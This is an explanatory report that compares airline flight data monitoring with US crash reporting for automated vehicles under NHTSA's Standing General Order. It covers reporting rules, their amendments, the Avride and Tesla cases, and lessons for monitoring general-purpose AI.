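# Automated vehicle crash reports and fleet data as a counterpart to flight data monitoring, and their lessons for general-purpose AI

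## Flight data monitoring and the records of automated vehicles

Flight data monitoring (FDM) is an airline's routine analysis of the data that its aircraft record on ordinary flights. Software searches each recording for exceedances, which are moments when a measurement such as speed, bank angle or rate of descent passed a limit the airline had set. Exceedances count even if no harm followed, because the purpose is to find hazards before they contribute to an accident. US airlines and regulators call the practice flight operational quality assurance (FOQA).

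Automated vehicles are the deployed AI systems closest to this arrangement. They record what they do, and their developers build them for stated roads and conditions. Their crash reports, mileage data and known failures are therefore good evidence on what such monitoring could offer general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI here means models that people use for a wide range of tasks, such as large language models, and the agents built on them.

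The UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), began developing flight data monitoring (FDM) with British airlines in the 1970s. *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013), the CAA's guidance manual for airlines, reports that the basic list of events in most programmes had changed little. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation standards, made FDM a standard for air transport aeroplanes above 27 tonnes from January 2005, and UK and European law now require it. FDM is voluntary in the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still lists as active its 2004 circular on how to run a programme, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance*.

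### From the recorder to corrective action

In flight data monitoring, a data acquisition unit gathers readings from the aircraft's sensors and sends one stream to the crash-protected recorder that accident investigators look for. It sends a second, often fuller stream to a quick access recorder, from which the airline retrieves the data by memory card or wireless link. Each recorded variable, such as airspeed or flap position, is called a parameter. When the FAA wrote its circular, some quick access recorders could already record more than 2,000 parameters, most of them usually once per second.

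On the ground, software converts the raw binary data into engineering units, checks their quality and runs every flight through a library of events. An event is a short rule that combines a quantity, a limit, a phase of flight and usually a minimum duration. One example is roll greater than x degrees for x seconds between two heights after take-off. The FAA's model list leaves these values of x to the airline. The basic set of events in the CAA's manual includes breaches of flight-manual speed limits, high and low approach speeds, excessive bank near the ground, hard landings and cockpit warnings.

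Most events have more than one trigger level. If an airline's procedures require the aircraft to be in landing configuration by 1,000 feet, the CAA suggests triggers at 1,000, 800 and 600 feet, ranging from normal to exceptional. In the FAA's example, an airline counts every bank angle beyond 45 degrees and watches the trend, but may contact the crew or investigate further if the angle reached 60 degrees. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Part-SPA* (2025), which covers offshore helicopters, distinguishes severity levels from risk levels, because judging risk also requires all the operator's other data. EASA also wants triggers low enough to catch departures from normal piloting practice, not only the severe deviations that crews must report anyway.

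Some limits come from flight manuals and operating procedures, others from the airline's own statistics. The CAA's manual works through a case with the load at touchdown, measured in g, for about 3,000 landings by first officers. The mean is 1.75 g and the variance 0.039. If the values follow a normal distribution, an alert for the hardest landing in 2,000 belongs 3.29 standard deviations above the mean:

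1.75 + 3.29 × √0.039 ≈ 2.4 g

In the same example, captains landed more softly, averaging 1.55 g. The combined data from both groups did not fit a normal curve, so a limit calculated from that data would have suited neither group.

Analysts then decide which events are valid. An accelerometer can stick and read 1.3 g in an aircraft at rest. A crew that sidesteps to a parallel runway will seem far off course if their position is measured against the radio beam of the original runway, even though they flew as intended. Even a valid event shows what happened but rarely why, so a trusted intermediary may call the pilots and ask.

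Rates matter more than single events, so airlines count hard landings per 1,000 landings, or turbulence encounters per 1,000 flying hours, and compare the rates across airports, runways, aircraft types and months. The choice of grouping can hide a problem. After a Boeing 767 landed hard at Bristol, UK accident investigators found that the operator had an unusually high rate of hard landings on runway 09 compared with the airport's other runway. The operator had sorted its data only by airport, and the rate for Bristol as a whole looked unremarkable. It also hadn't set a rate above which it would act. The CAA now recommends that airlines analyse landings by runway and set a maximum rate.

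Corrective action can be modest. One operator, reviewing its go-arounds (approaches that the crew breaks off to climb away), found a flight on which the crew took more than 30 seconds after selecting the flaps to raise the landing gear. It added go-arounds to the next round of simulator checks, where crews saw how easily they forgot the gear when the monitoring pilot omitted the "positive climb" call. After such a change, an airline keeps monitoring the original measure and related ones, in case the change has only moved the risk elsewhere.

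### A worked example: the unstable approach

In a stabilised approach, the aircraft has the right path, speed and configuration, and suitable thrust and rate of descent, by a defined height. If the approach is not stabilised, the crew should normally go around. Many crews continue instead, and most of them land without incident, so a count of accidents alone would miss nearly all of these approaches. The CAA's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) warns that crews and airlines misread these uneventful landings as proof that the margin was acceptable. On the CAA's data for 2024–2025, continuing an unstable approach is 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse event, most often a hard or deep landing or a tail strike.

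An airline needs numerical criteria to find unstable approaches in flight data. *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022) provides a full set, as a starting point and not as official EASA guidance. It was published by Data4Safety, a European programme that EASA coordinates and that includes airlines, manufacturers and national authorities. The participants tested the algorithm on about 1.4 million flights by eight aircraft models. It applies twelve criteria, most with two thresholds, to the last 1,000 feet of the descent. Six of the twelve serve as examples here. Vref is the reference landing speed for the aircraft's weight and flap setting, the glideslope is the radio beam that marks the correct descent path, and a dot is one division on the instrument that displays it.

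| Criterion | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High airspeed | Over Vref + 20 knots for 3 seconds | Over Vref + 35 knots for 3 seconds |
| Low airspeed | Under Vref − 5 knots for 3 seconds | Under Vref − 10 knots for 3 seconds |
| Fast descent | Over 1,200 feet per minute for 5 seconds | Over 1,500 feet per minute for 3 seconds |
| Roll | Over 15 degrees for 3 seconds | Over 30 degrees for 3 seconds |
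| Off the glideslope | Over 1 dot for 5 seconds | Over 2 dots for 5 seconds |
| Late flap extension | None | Any change of more than 2 degrees or one notch |

The severity of a breach depends on the aircraft's height. Between 1,000 and 500 feet, passing the first threshold is severity level 1 and passing the second is level 2A. Below 500 feet, the same breaches are levels 2B and 3. The algorithm classifies an approach as unstable if at least three different criteria reach level 1 or 2A, or if a single criterion reaches level 2B or 3.

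An aircraft that flies 25 knots above Vref for four seconds at 800 feet breaches one criterion at level 1, and the algorithm does not flag the approach. At 400 feet, the same excess speed is a level 2B breach, which is enough by itself to flag the approach. At 800 feet, the algorithm would flag it only if there were two more breaches, such as a descent at 1,300 feet per minute for six seconds and a late flap movement. The approach would then count as unstable at level 2A, the highest level among the three breaches.

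Much of the work went into reducing false alarms. When the team tried a lower limit on descent rate, such as 1,000 feet per minute, and a shorter duration of 3 seconds, the algorithm flagged many sound approaches. (The FAA's circular gives 1,000 feet per minute as its example of a threshold.) Glideslope readings also swing widely in the last 200 feet of a good approach, and they are meaningless at runways without the radio beam, so Data4Safety stopped applying that criterion below 500 feet. It has validated the rules only for jets above 27,000 kg and tells operators to adjust the values to their own fleets.

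### Reports that depend on an event

Aviation also relies on event-triggered reports, which are made only after a defined occurrence. The UK CAA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2026), which draws on both mandatory and voluntary reports, defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected. Someone has to notice the event, recognise it as reportable and write it down. FDM doesn't depend on these steps, and it also covers uneventful flights, which must be counted to calculate any rate.

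The two methods work best together. A hard landing should leave three records: a crew report with the circumstances, an FDM event with the measurements, and an engineering report on any damage. If FDM reveals a serious incident that nobody reported, the crew should then file a report, under the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, the regulator's accepted way of complying with the FDM rule. An airline may also submit one occurrence report for several minor FDM events, such as repeated rushed approaches at the same airfield, that would not be reportable individually. The CAA used both sources when it found in 2026 that crews were continuing more unstable approaches to landing.

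### What the method depends on

An exceedance is meaningful only if the normal range is known. Airlines have an advantage because flight manuals and standard operating procedures already set speeds, heights and configurations for each phase of flight. Most programmes also keep a set of measurements from every flight, including those with no events, to establish what is normal at a given airport or weight. These measurements reveal trends before anyone crosses a limit.

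Recording has to be close to complete. Under the CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, the UK requirement applies to every individual aircraft in scope, not just those the operator picks. European guidance long set no minimum performance for collecting, processing or analysing the data, and no minimum list of risks to monitor. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) cites these gaps as reasons for new conditions, which take effect two years after publication. Offshore helicopter operators, for instance, will need valid data from at least 60% of their flights over the past year, or 80% if they fly 20 or more of the helicopters concerned. They will also have to notice within 22 days or 10 flights that a helicopter has stopped delivering data, and validate 80% of significant events within 15 days.

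A rate also needs a denominator. Here it is exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could have happened, such as landings, flying hours or, on the road, miles driven. Ten hard landings in a month could be a bad record or a good one, depending on how many landings there were. An airline knows its exposure exactly because the system that detects the events also counts the flights.

Finally, pilots have to tolerate being recorded all day. The CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* sets out the UK legal requirement that a programme be non-punitive and protect the sources of its data. In practice, this protection depends on a written agreement between the airline and its pilots. At US airlines, the person who can link data to a named crew is a gatekeeper, normally a member of the pilots' association. Under the FAA's model plan, that link is permanently removed seven business days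 after the data arrive. The FAA also promises not to use data from an approved programme for enforcement, and federal rules protect the information airlines share with it from public disclosure.

The protection has limits. A sample agreement reproduced by the CAA, based on one a UK operator had used for years, allows the airline to learn a pilot's identity if the same pilot causes repeated events and would benefit from extra training. If a single event seriously endangered the aircraft, the pilots' organisation will normally consider a request from the airline to lift anonymity. The CAA reports that such steps are very rare, and that airlines must weigh the chance of a repeat against the damage to crews' trust.

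### Automated vehicles and their stated domain

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 has no automation, and a Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. Level 2 driver assistance does both while a human supervises. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task but may ask a human to take over. A Level 4 system needs no human in the conditions it is designed for, and a Level 5 system could drive anywhere. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems (ADS). The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mainly distinguishes between Level 2 and ADS, as its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* (SGO) explains. The order requires named companies to report certain crashes that involve Level 2 driver assistance or ADS.

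The operational design domain (ODD) of a driving system is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for, including roads, places, speeds and weather. Suppose a robotaxi's ODD is the surface streets of one city, at up to 45 miles per hour, without snow. The car can record its position, its speed and the weather, so software can check whether it was outside these limits at every second of every trip, much as an airline's software checks flap positions against height. NHTSA's crash form includes a field for whether the vehicle was within its ODD at the time of the crash.

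The parallel is limited because an ODD specifies where and when the system may drive but includes little about how well it should drive there. Limits on behaviour have to come from elsewhere, as with California's threshold for hard braking. They are also harder to choose than in aviation, where every approach ends at a runway and the correct speed follows from the aircraft's weight and flap setting. A hard stop on a city street may be a mistake, or it may be the right response to a child who has run into the road.

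### Fleets and private cars

Telemetry is the data that a vehicle records and sends to its manufacturer or operator. According to NHTSA, an ADS typically works with several sensors and cameras and has relatively advanced recording and telemetry, so the company can generally report a crash promptly and in detail. In a robotaxi fleet, one company runs the cars, gathers their data and knows how many miles they drove, much as an airline knows how many landings its aircraft made.

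Many privately owned Level 2 cars, by contrast, record little about whether the automation was on or how a crash unfolded, and the ways these cars send data to the manufacturer vary widely. If the air bags deploy while the system is engaged, a manufacturer with good telemetry may know almost at once, though perhaps not whether anyone was hurt. A manufacturer without it may have to wait for the owner to complain, and may not learn that the system was involved if the owner never mentions it. It is equally hard for such a manufacturer to establish exposure, the number of miles driven with the system on.

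The non-punitive rule has no obvious counterpart in either case. A driverless car has no pilot who might fear losing a licence, and the company that holds the recording is usually the one whose product may be at fault.

US evidence on these vehicles comes from the SGO, the companies' own mileage studies, and complaints from the public. California also has two kinds of report of its own, covering disengagements in testing and certain driving events.

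| US data source | What triggers a record |
|---|---|
| SGO, vehicles with an ADS | A crash with the ADS in use within 30 seconds of it, and a death, a trip to hospital, a struck pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an air bag deployment, a tow-away or certain property damage |
| SGO, vehicles with Level 2 driver assistance | A crash with the system in use within 30 seconds of it, and a death, a trip to hospital, a struck vulnerable road user or an air bag deployment |
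| California disengagement reports | A switch out of autonomous mode during testing because the technology failed or safety required it |
| California driving-event reports | Braking beyond a set limit, or a vehicle immobilization (a stop in a traffic lane from which a driverless vehicle cannot continue until someone retrieves or drives it) |
| Manufacturers' mileage studies | No trigger: the company counts all miles driven and the crashes that occurred in them |
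| Complaints to NHTSA | Anyone notices a safety problem and reports it |

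## Federal crash reports and what they revealed

Before June 2021, US companies had no general duty to tell NHTSA that a vehicle had crashed while driving itself. The agency learned of such crashes from the news, police and local officials, or companies that chose to report them, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Some manufacturers filed early warning reports under an older rule, but these were of little use for driving automation. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency's case for renewing the SGO, describes their gaps. They came in quarterly and did not identify vehicles with an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. They covered a death only if someone had already made a claim or alleged a defect. Low-volume manufacturers did not have to report injuries, and companies that only operated automated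 vehicles did not have to report at all.

The Safety Act, the federal law on vehicle defects, lets NHTSA demand reports from any person "by general or special order", so the agency could require crash reports without first writing a regulation. It sent *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) to carmakers, parts suppliers, software developers and operators of shuttles and robotaxis. The order is an enforcement tool, meant to alert NHTSA to crashes early enough to spot safety defects and see that manufacturers recall the affected vehicles. Much of the later argument about the data comes from people who want to use it for other purposes, above all comparing companies.

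### What a company must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has been in force since 16 June 2025. It binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in 2026. These companies make vehicles, make driving systems, or operate vehicles with an ADS. Private owners and drivers have no duty under it.

To be reportable, a crash must happen on a public road in the United States, and the driving system must have been engaged at some time between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. A crash in Fremont, California, in October 2021 shows why this period starts before the impact. A car belonging to Pony.ai, a developer that was testing driverless vehicles in the state, hit a centre divider and a traffic sign about 2.5 seconds after its driving system had shut down. The shutdown was the failure, but the crash would not have been reportable if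 the SGO had covered only systems that were on at the moment of impact. Pony.ai later recalled three vehicles to correct the software.

Level 2 cars raise the same problem in another way, because a driver who grabs the wheel just before a crash may switch the system off. NHTSA justifies the 30-second window on the grounds that a handover takes time and that drivers can be wrong about whether they or the car is in control, which is known as mode confusion. Since 2023, NHTSA has also counted failed attempts to switch the system on as "engaged". The drawback of a wide window is that it includes some crashes to which the automation contributed nothing.

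The SGO defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind swerves into a parked van, the robotaxi is involved because its braking contributed to the impact. NHTSA made the definition broad and objective so that companies would have few judgement calls to make. But if the swerving car misses the van, there is no crash to report.

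A company's deadline for reporting a crash runs from when it has notice, which means it has received information from any source, in any form, that a reportable crash happened or is alleged to have happened. The information can come from telemetry, a lawsuit, a news story or a customer's phone call, and the company need not have verified it. The company must file what it has by the deadline and send an update if it learns something important. NHTSA tells users of the data that companies don't have to look for further details. The published files are therefore lists of alleged crashes, and some entries have many blanks.

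Reporting deadlines depend on the severity of the crash. A company has five calendar days to report a crash in which someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vulnerable road user was hit. A vulnerable road user is anyone not riding in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. It doesn't matter which vehicle's air bag deployed or which vehicle the injured person was in. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle had to be towed.

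Companies must report less serious ADS crashes by the 15th of the following month if property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must still report a crash if their vehicle was the only one involved, or if it struck another vehicle or an object. The exemption therefore mainly covers cases in which someone else bumped a stationary robotaxi. Level 2 driver assistance has no monthly reporting requirement. Some typical crashes fall under the rules as follows.

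| Crash | ADS engaged | Level 2 driver assistance engaged |
|---|---|---|
| The car knocks down and bruises a cyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| The car hits a parked van and needs a tow, with no injury and no air bag deployment | Report within five days | No report |
| The car hits a parked van, causes $600 of damage and drives on | Monthly report | No report |
| Another driver bumps the car at a red light and causes $3,000 of damage | Monthly report | No report |
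| Another driver bumps the car at a red light and causes $600 of damage | No report | No report |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also refer the matter to the Department of Justice, which can sue to compel an answer.

### Three amendments

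NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued only weeks after the original, moved report filing to a web portal without changing the order's substance. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) relaxed one deadline, and the 2025 amendment loosened the requirements much more.

| Rule | June 2021 | April 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or transport to hospital | One day, with an update on day ten | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days |
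| Vulnerable road user | Any involvement: one day, with an update on day ten | Any involvement: one day, with an update on day ten | Only if struck: five days |
| Air bag deployment | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days | Five days for an ADS, none for Level 2 |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with the $1,000 test |
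| Month with nothing to report | Company must confirm this | Company must confirm this | No report |
| Maximum daily penalty | $22,992 | $26,315 | $27,874 |

In November 2021 the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to replace its one-day and ten-day crash reports with a single report after five days. The association argued that this would ease the burden and still give the agency timely information (Auto Innovators, 2021). NHTSA had wanted the first report within a day so that it could follow up at once, and the second on day ten because the company would know more by then. A month later NHTSA (2021) agreed to five days for crashes that involved only a tow-away or an air bag. It kept the one-day rule for deaths and hospital cases until 2025.

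By then NHTSA had several years of experience with the one-day rule. The rule required companies to have staff available on weekends and holidays, but the agency often did not begin its own follow-up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly, outside the SGO, as soon as they learned of a particularly noteworthy crash. This suggests that the extra four days do little harm, although NHTSA now relies on companies to contact it voluntarily when a crash is serious enough to need investigators the next day.

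Other changes affect what the files contain. The earlier versions counted a crash as involving a vulnerable road user if, for example, a cyclist had allegedly influenced the driving of a vehicle that then hit something else. Now a vehicle in the crash must hit the cyclist. Until 2025, the vehicle's maker, the software developer and the operator might each have had to report the same crash. NHTSA found that the duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion, so one report is now enough unless the companies hold different information.

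Ending the monthly "nothing to report" confirmation also reduced paperwork, but it removed a small check. When every company had to file something each month, NHTSA could see when one had stopped filing. Now a company that files nothing may have had no crashes, or it may have missed one.

NHTSA says that most crashes reportable before June 2025 still are, and that the ones it dropped from the requirement had rarely led to follow-up. Even so, anyone comparing 2024 with 2026 has to allow for the rule change before concluding that crashes rose or fell.

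### How many reports arrive

Between mid-June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. At that pace, reported crashes over a full year would total roughly 950 for ADS and 1,440 for Level 2.

The agency has also published forecasts that are much higher than these counts. US law requires federal agencies to estimate the paperwork they impose, so NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) assumes 5,425 ADS crash reports and 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year. The ADS figure is nearly six times the annual pace of late 2025, and the Level 2 figure is more than two and a half times. NHTSA first described the Level 2 estimate as high-end and allowed for more cars with the technology, but in May 2026 it called the estimate consistent with the reports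 it had received under the new rules. That is hard to reconcile with 787 Level 2 crashes in six and a half months, unless reporting rose steeply in 2026 or the agency was counting reports differently. The counts of 517 and 787 are the better guide to how much the SGO collects.

NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of work, shared among an engineer, two managers and a lawyer. Including updates, it forecasts 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version, at a labour cost of about $2.4 million. That is about 175 hours for each of the 110 companies the agency expects on average, though companies with many cars on the road will have far more to do.

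NHTSA also expects companies to have to update 9% of five-day Level 2 reports with new information, compared with 4% of five-day ADS reports. This fits the difference in telemetry between private cars and robotaxi fleets.

### From crash report to recall

Avride, a start-up that runs robotaxis in Texas, is the clearest case of crash reports leading to a remedy. It began carrying public passengers in Dallas through Uber in December 2025. In one of its reports from that month, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 driving itself in the left lane began to move into the right lane and collided with a heavy truck that was going straight ahead. The car was travelling at 7 miles per hour, and the report lists property damage but no injuries.

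This was a minor city collision, but more reports followed from Dallas and Austin. NHTSA's defects office watched video of each crash and grouped the crashes by what the driving system had failed to do. NHTSA's *Investigation* summary lists three kinds of behaviour: changing lanes, responding to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, and responding to stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. On 6 May 2026 the office opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a formal defect investigation. The agency wrote that the crashes might amount to traffic violations and might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" (quoted in Reuters, *US Opens Probe Into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas*, 2026).

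Sources differ on the number of crashes. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, an online case summary based on press coverage from May, gives 16, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride writes that the agency cited 21 incidents, which the company had reported between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one person was hurt, with a minor injury that did not require hospital care.

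On 26 June NHTSA asked Avride for more information about the 21 incidents and any others like them. Avride's recall report is dated 19 August, 15 weeks after the investigation opened. It covers 223 vehicles with software older than version RC-01-05. NHTSA (2026) describes these vehicles as liable to change lanes, merge or veer without yielding. Avride was due to finish updating the whole fleet by the end of August. The description of the defect closely matches the lane-change crashes but does not mention the stationary objects that had also concerned investigators in May.

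The monthly track probably made this case possible. As far as the published accounts show, most of the crashes damaged property and hurt nobody. A Level 2 car that repeatedly sideswiped other cars at 7 miles per hour would generate no SGO reports until someone went to hospital or an air bag went off. Avride's cars may also have cut in front of many drivers who braked in time, but the SGO does not cover near misses. An airline's software would have flagged the equivalent in flight data.

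A single crash was enough to lead to Pony.ai's recall because the fault was specific and the company could trace it in its own logs. The cause tends to be harder to establish in Level 2 crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal body that investigates transport accidents, examined two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, involving Fords with driver assistance. In the Philadelphia crash, a Ford hit two stationary cars in the left lane of a motorway, killing two people. NTSB investigators found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the system just before either crash. The safety issues they identified included drivers impaired by alcohol and weak federal oversight of partial automation. An SGO report can quickly show that a Level 2 system was on and that someone died, but separating the driver's part from the system's takes a full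 investigation.

Across all companies, NHTSA says that following up on reported crashes contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. The count does not include Avride's recall, which came later. The agency does not say how many of these investigations and recalls complaints or press coverage would have led to anyway, so the figures don't show how much difference the reports made.

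### Patterns and rates

The reports are most useful for showing that similar crashes keep happening. Each form records the vehicle's movement before the crash, what it hit, the type of road and a short narrative, so an analyst can sort the crashes and look for clusters. Wiacek (2026) applied this method for NHTSA in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, which covers 1,493 separate crashes in which an ADS had been engaged during the 30-second window. A cluster gives the agency a reason to ask for video and logs, as with Avride, but it does not prove a defect. Espeland (2026) gives descriptive statistics from the same source in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* and expressly makes no claims about safety.

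The reports cannot show how often a system crashes, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. Suppose one robotaxi company reports 40 crashes and another reports 10. If the first drove 10 million miles and the second 1 million, the second crashed more often, at 10 crashes per million miles against 4. When the investigation opened, Avride responded that its incidents had steadily become less frequent relative to its mileage. That may be true, but the SGO data include no mileage to check it against. The studies that do include mileage come from the manufacturers and are also open to question.

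For Level 2 driver assistance, the crash count is also unreliable, because telemetry differs so much between manufacturers. NHTSA warns against assuming that the data statistically represent all crashes. A carmaker may therefore report many crashes because it has good telemetry, a large fleet, drivers who use the system often, or a poor system. Some reports also arrive late or not at all, and companies redact some narratives, which makes even finding patterns harder.

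The $1,000 rule creates a narrower blind spot. If a robotaxi tends to stop abruptly, other drivers will run into the back of it. Since the other vehicle does the striking, the collisions that cause little damage now go unreported. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the automated vehicle is stationary, but says that it still receives reports of crashes with injuries or air bag deployments and that reports of minor bumps rarely gave it anything to act on. This is a reasonable use of investigators' time, though it means the agency will notice abrupt stopping later than it would have before 2025.

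### The 2026 renewal

An agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information on this scale, and the approval lasts three years. NHTSA put its latest request out for comment in March 2026 and received 14 responses, four of them from one person. Most supported keeping the SGO with changes. NHTSA answered the comments in its notice of 26 May but made no changes.

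The responses in the notice are grouped by topic and seldom identify who asked for what. According to its footnotes, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports commented on the definitions and the published data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, and the transport departments of Virginia and Texas commented on the reporting requirements and the publication of data. Motor vehicle administrators also took part through their association.

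Several of the proposals would have made the SGO more like flight data monitoring. One was to add near-misses and cases where the automation successfully intervened and no impact occurred. NHTSA refused because this would increase the reporting burden and because it had just narrowed the SGO to the kinds of incident that had most informed its investigations.

If each near-miss required another two-hour form, 10,000 reports a year would more than double the hours that the whole programme now takes, and a large fleet could quickly produce that many if near-misses were loosely defined. Airlines avoid this burden because software counts the events. The burden is therefore a strong reason not to put near-misses through the present form, but a weaker reason not to count events automatically when they pass a fixed threshold. NHTSA does not discuss that option in its reply.

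Another proposal was to collect total mileage, which would have made it possible to calculate crash rates. NHTSA answered that the SGO is an early-warning mechanism built on individual crashes and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. The agency can ask a company for mileage once an investigation is under way. This approach makes sense for a defects office, since 21 similar crashes deserve attention however far the vehicles drove. But the public and the states cannot calculate a crash rate from federal data, although fleet operators already have their own mileage.

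The agency also declined to require more detailed ODD categories or data on traffic congestion and signal timing, since it can ask for them later if a pattern suggests they matter. Some wanted the reports independently verified. The agency replied that verification would delay them, and that it already checks police reports, media coverage and complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. It did promise to consider presenting the data in ways that would help researchers.

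Industry wanted lighter reporting requirements under the SGO. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days, and both it and the Texas transport department questioned NHTSA's estimates of the reporting burden. NHTSA kept the deadline and the estimates, saying that some crashes are complex but many reports are straightforward. One commenter wanted Level 2 driver assistance removed from the SGO. The agency replied that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations and that the technology was still changing.

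Others objected to the breadth of the word "crash". William Kenton Marsh, chief executive of the company Robo Shepherd, argued that the term is loaded and covers many events a manufacturer cannot influence. Marsh (2026), in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, called for standard definitions, categories and metrics instead. His complaint has some merit when people read the totals as a verdict on the technology. But NHTSA also has a sound reason for keeping the definition. If companies could leave out crashes they considered unavoidable, each would be deciding its own responsibility before the regulator had seen the evidence.

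NHTSA intends to replace the SGO with a permanent regulation, which would reopen all these questions, including the length of the 30-second window. The agency was still drafting the proposed rule at the end of July 2026. The current version of the SGO runs until April 2028.

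## Late, missing, redacted and false crash reports

The SGO works only if a company learns of a crash, files on time, and describes what happened fully and truthfully. Reporting has failed at each of these steps since 2021. Some gaps occur because equipment fails, such as a car's modem that sends no data, and others because people chose to leave information out.

### Crashes that never reach the manufacturer

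Differences in telemetry can distort crash counts even if every company obeys the SGO. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable Level 2 crashes in a year. The first company's cars transmit data after most crashes, and it reports 90. The second learns of a crash only if the customer contacts it and mentions the driver assistance, and it reports 15. Both have complied with the SGO, but the first appears to have had six times as many crashes.

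Even a company with good telemetry misses crashes. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports NHTSA's findings from a long investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance. A crashed Tesla can send data only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna has survived. Tesla also receives data mainly from crashes that fire a pyrotechnic device, such as an air bag or a seat-belt pretensioner. Air bags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes nationwide in 2021.

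Many of the other 82% would not be reportable for a Level 2 car. The worrying cases are reportable crashes in which no airbag or other restraint fired, such as when a cyclist is knocked down at low speed or a passenger goes to hospital with a neck injury. NHTSA concluded that Tesla did not know about every Autopilot crash, or even every severe one. The agency's own review found crashes that Tesla had not learned of through telemetry.

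Most of the other Level 2 manufacturers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to file a claim after a crash. This partly explains why Tesla reports so many more crashes than they do, but NHTSA wrote that telemetry did not fully account for the difference. The agency therefore looked at what had happened in each crash as well as the crash counts. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died.

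Investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact in 109 of these frontal crashes. In 59 of them, the driver would have seen it for at least five seconds. This evidence supported a finding that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled every model equipped with it. NHTSA did not need to know the true number of Autopilot crashes to reach this result.

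The investigation needed a great deal of material from Tesla. For the 510 most recent crashes, investigators relied mainly on the company's written narratives and had video and logs for only some. Across the whole set, they could not classify 131 crashes. They set aside another 81 because Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash, so a raw count of allegations would also have included some crashes that should not be counted.

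Critics put more of the blame on the companies. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) accuses many of them of drastically underreporting crashes and complains that the 2025 amendment did nothing about it. The statement gives no figures, and a manufacturer with poor telemetry may be reporting every crash it knows about. But companies decide what their cars record and transmit. The SGO doesn't require them to improve their telemetry, and a manufacturer that does can expect to file more reports, face more questions from investigators and rank worse in any table of crash counts.

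### Reports that arrive months late

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). The agency had noticed that Tesla submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes happened. The order required most of these reports within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla filed many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. NHTSA (2025) wrote that Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem, which the company said it had fixed.

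In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter dated 25 September, NHTSA listed 123 suspect reports and asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash. It also asked about suspected failures in the process, such as communication modules in some cars that might not have worked as designed, apart from any crash damage. It requested a history of outages since August 2021, including failures of the software that searches Tesla's databases.

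NHTSA revised the letter on 10 October and asked about the sources of notice that Tesla had entered on the late reports. These sources included an "Internal Data Process Review", a data privacy request, an employee's spoken remark and the NTSB. Tesla seems to have learned of some crashes by accident or from federal investigators. NHTSA also understood that certain data sources had failed to identify reportable crashes, and that Tesla had begun going back through this "older data". It asked whether the search was complete.

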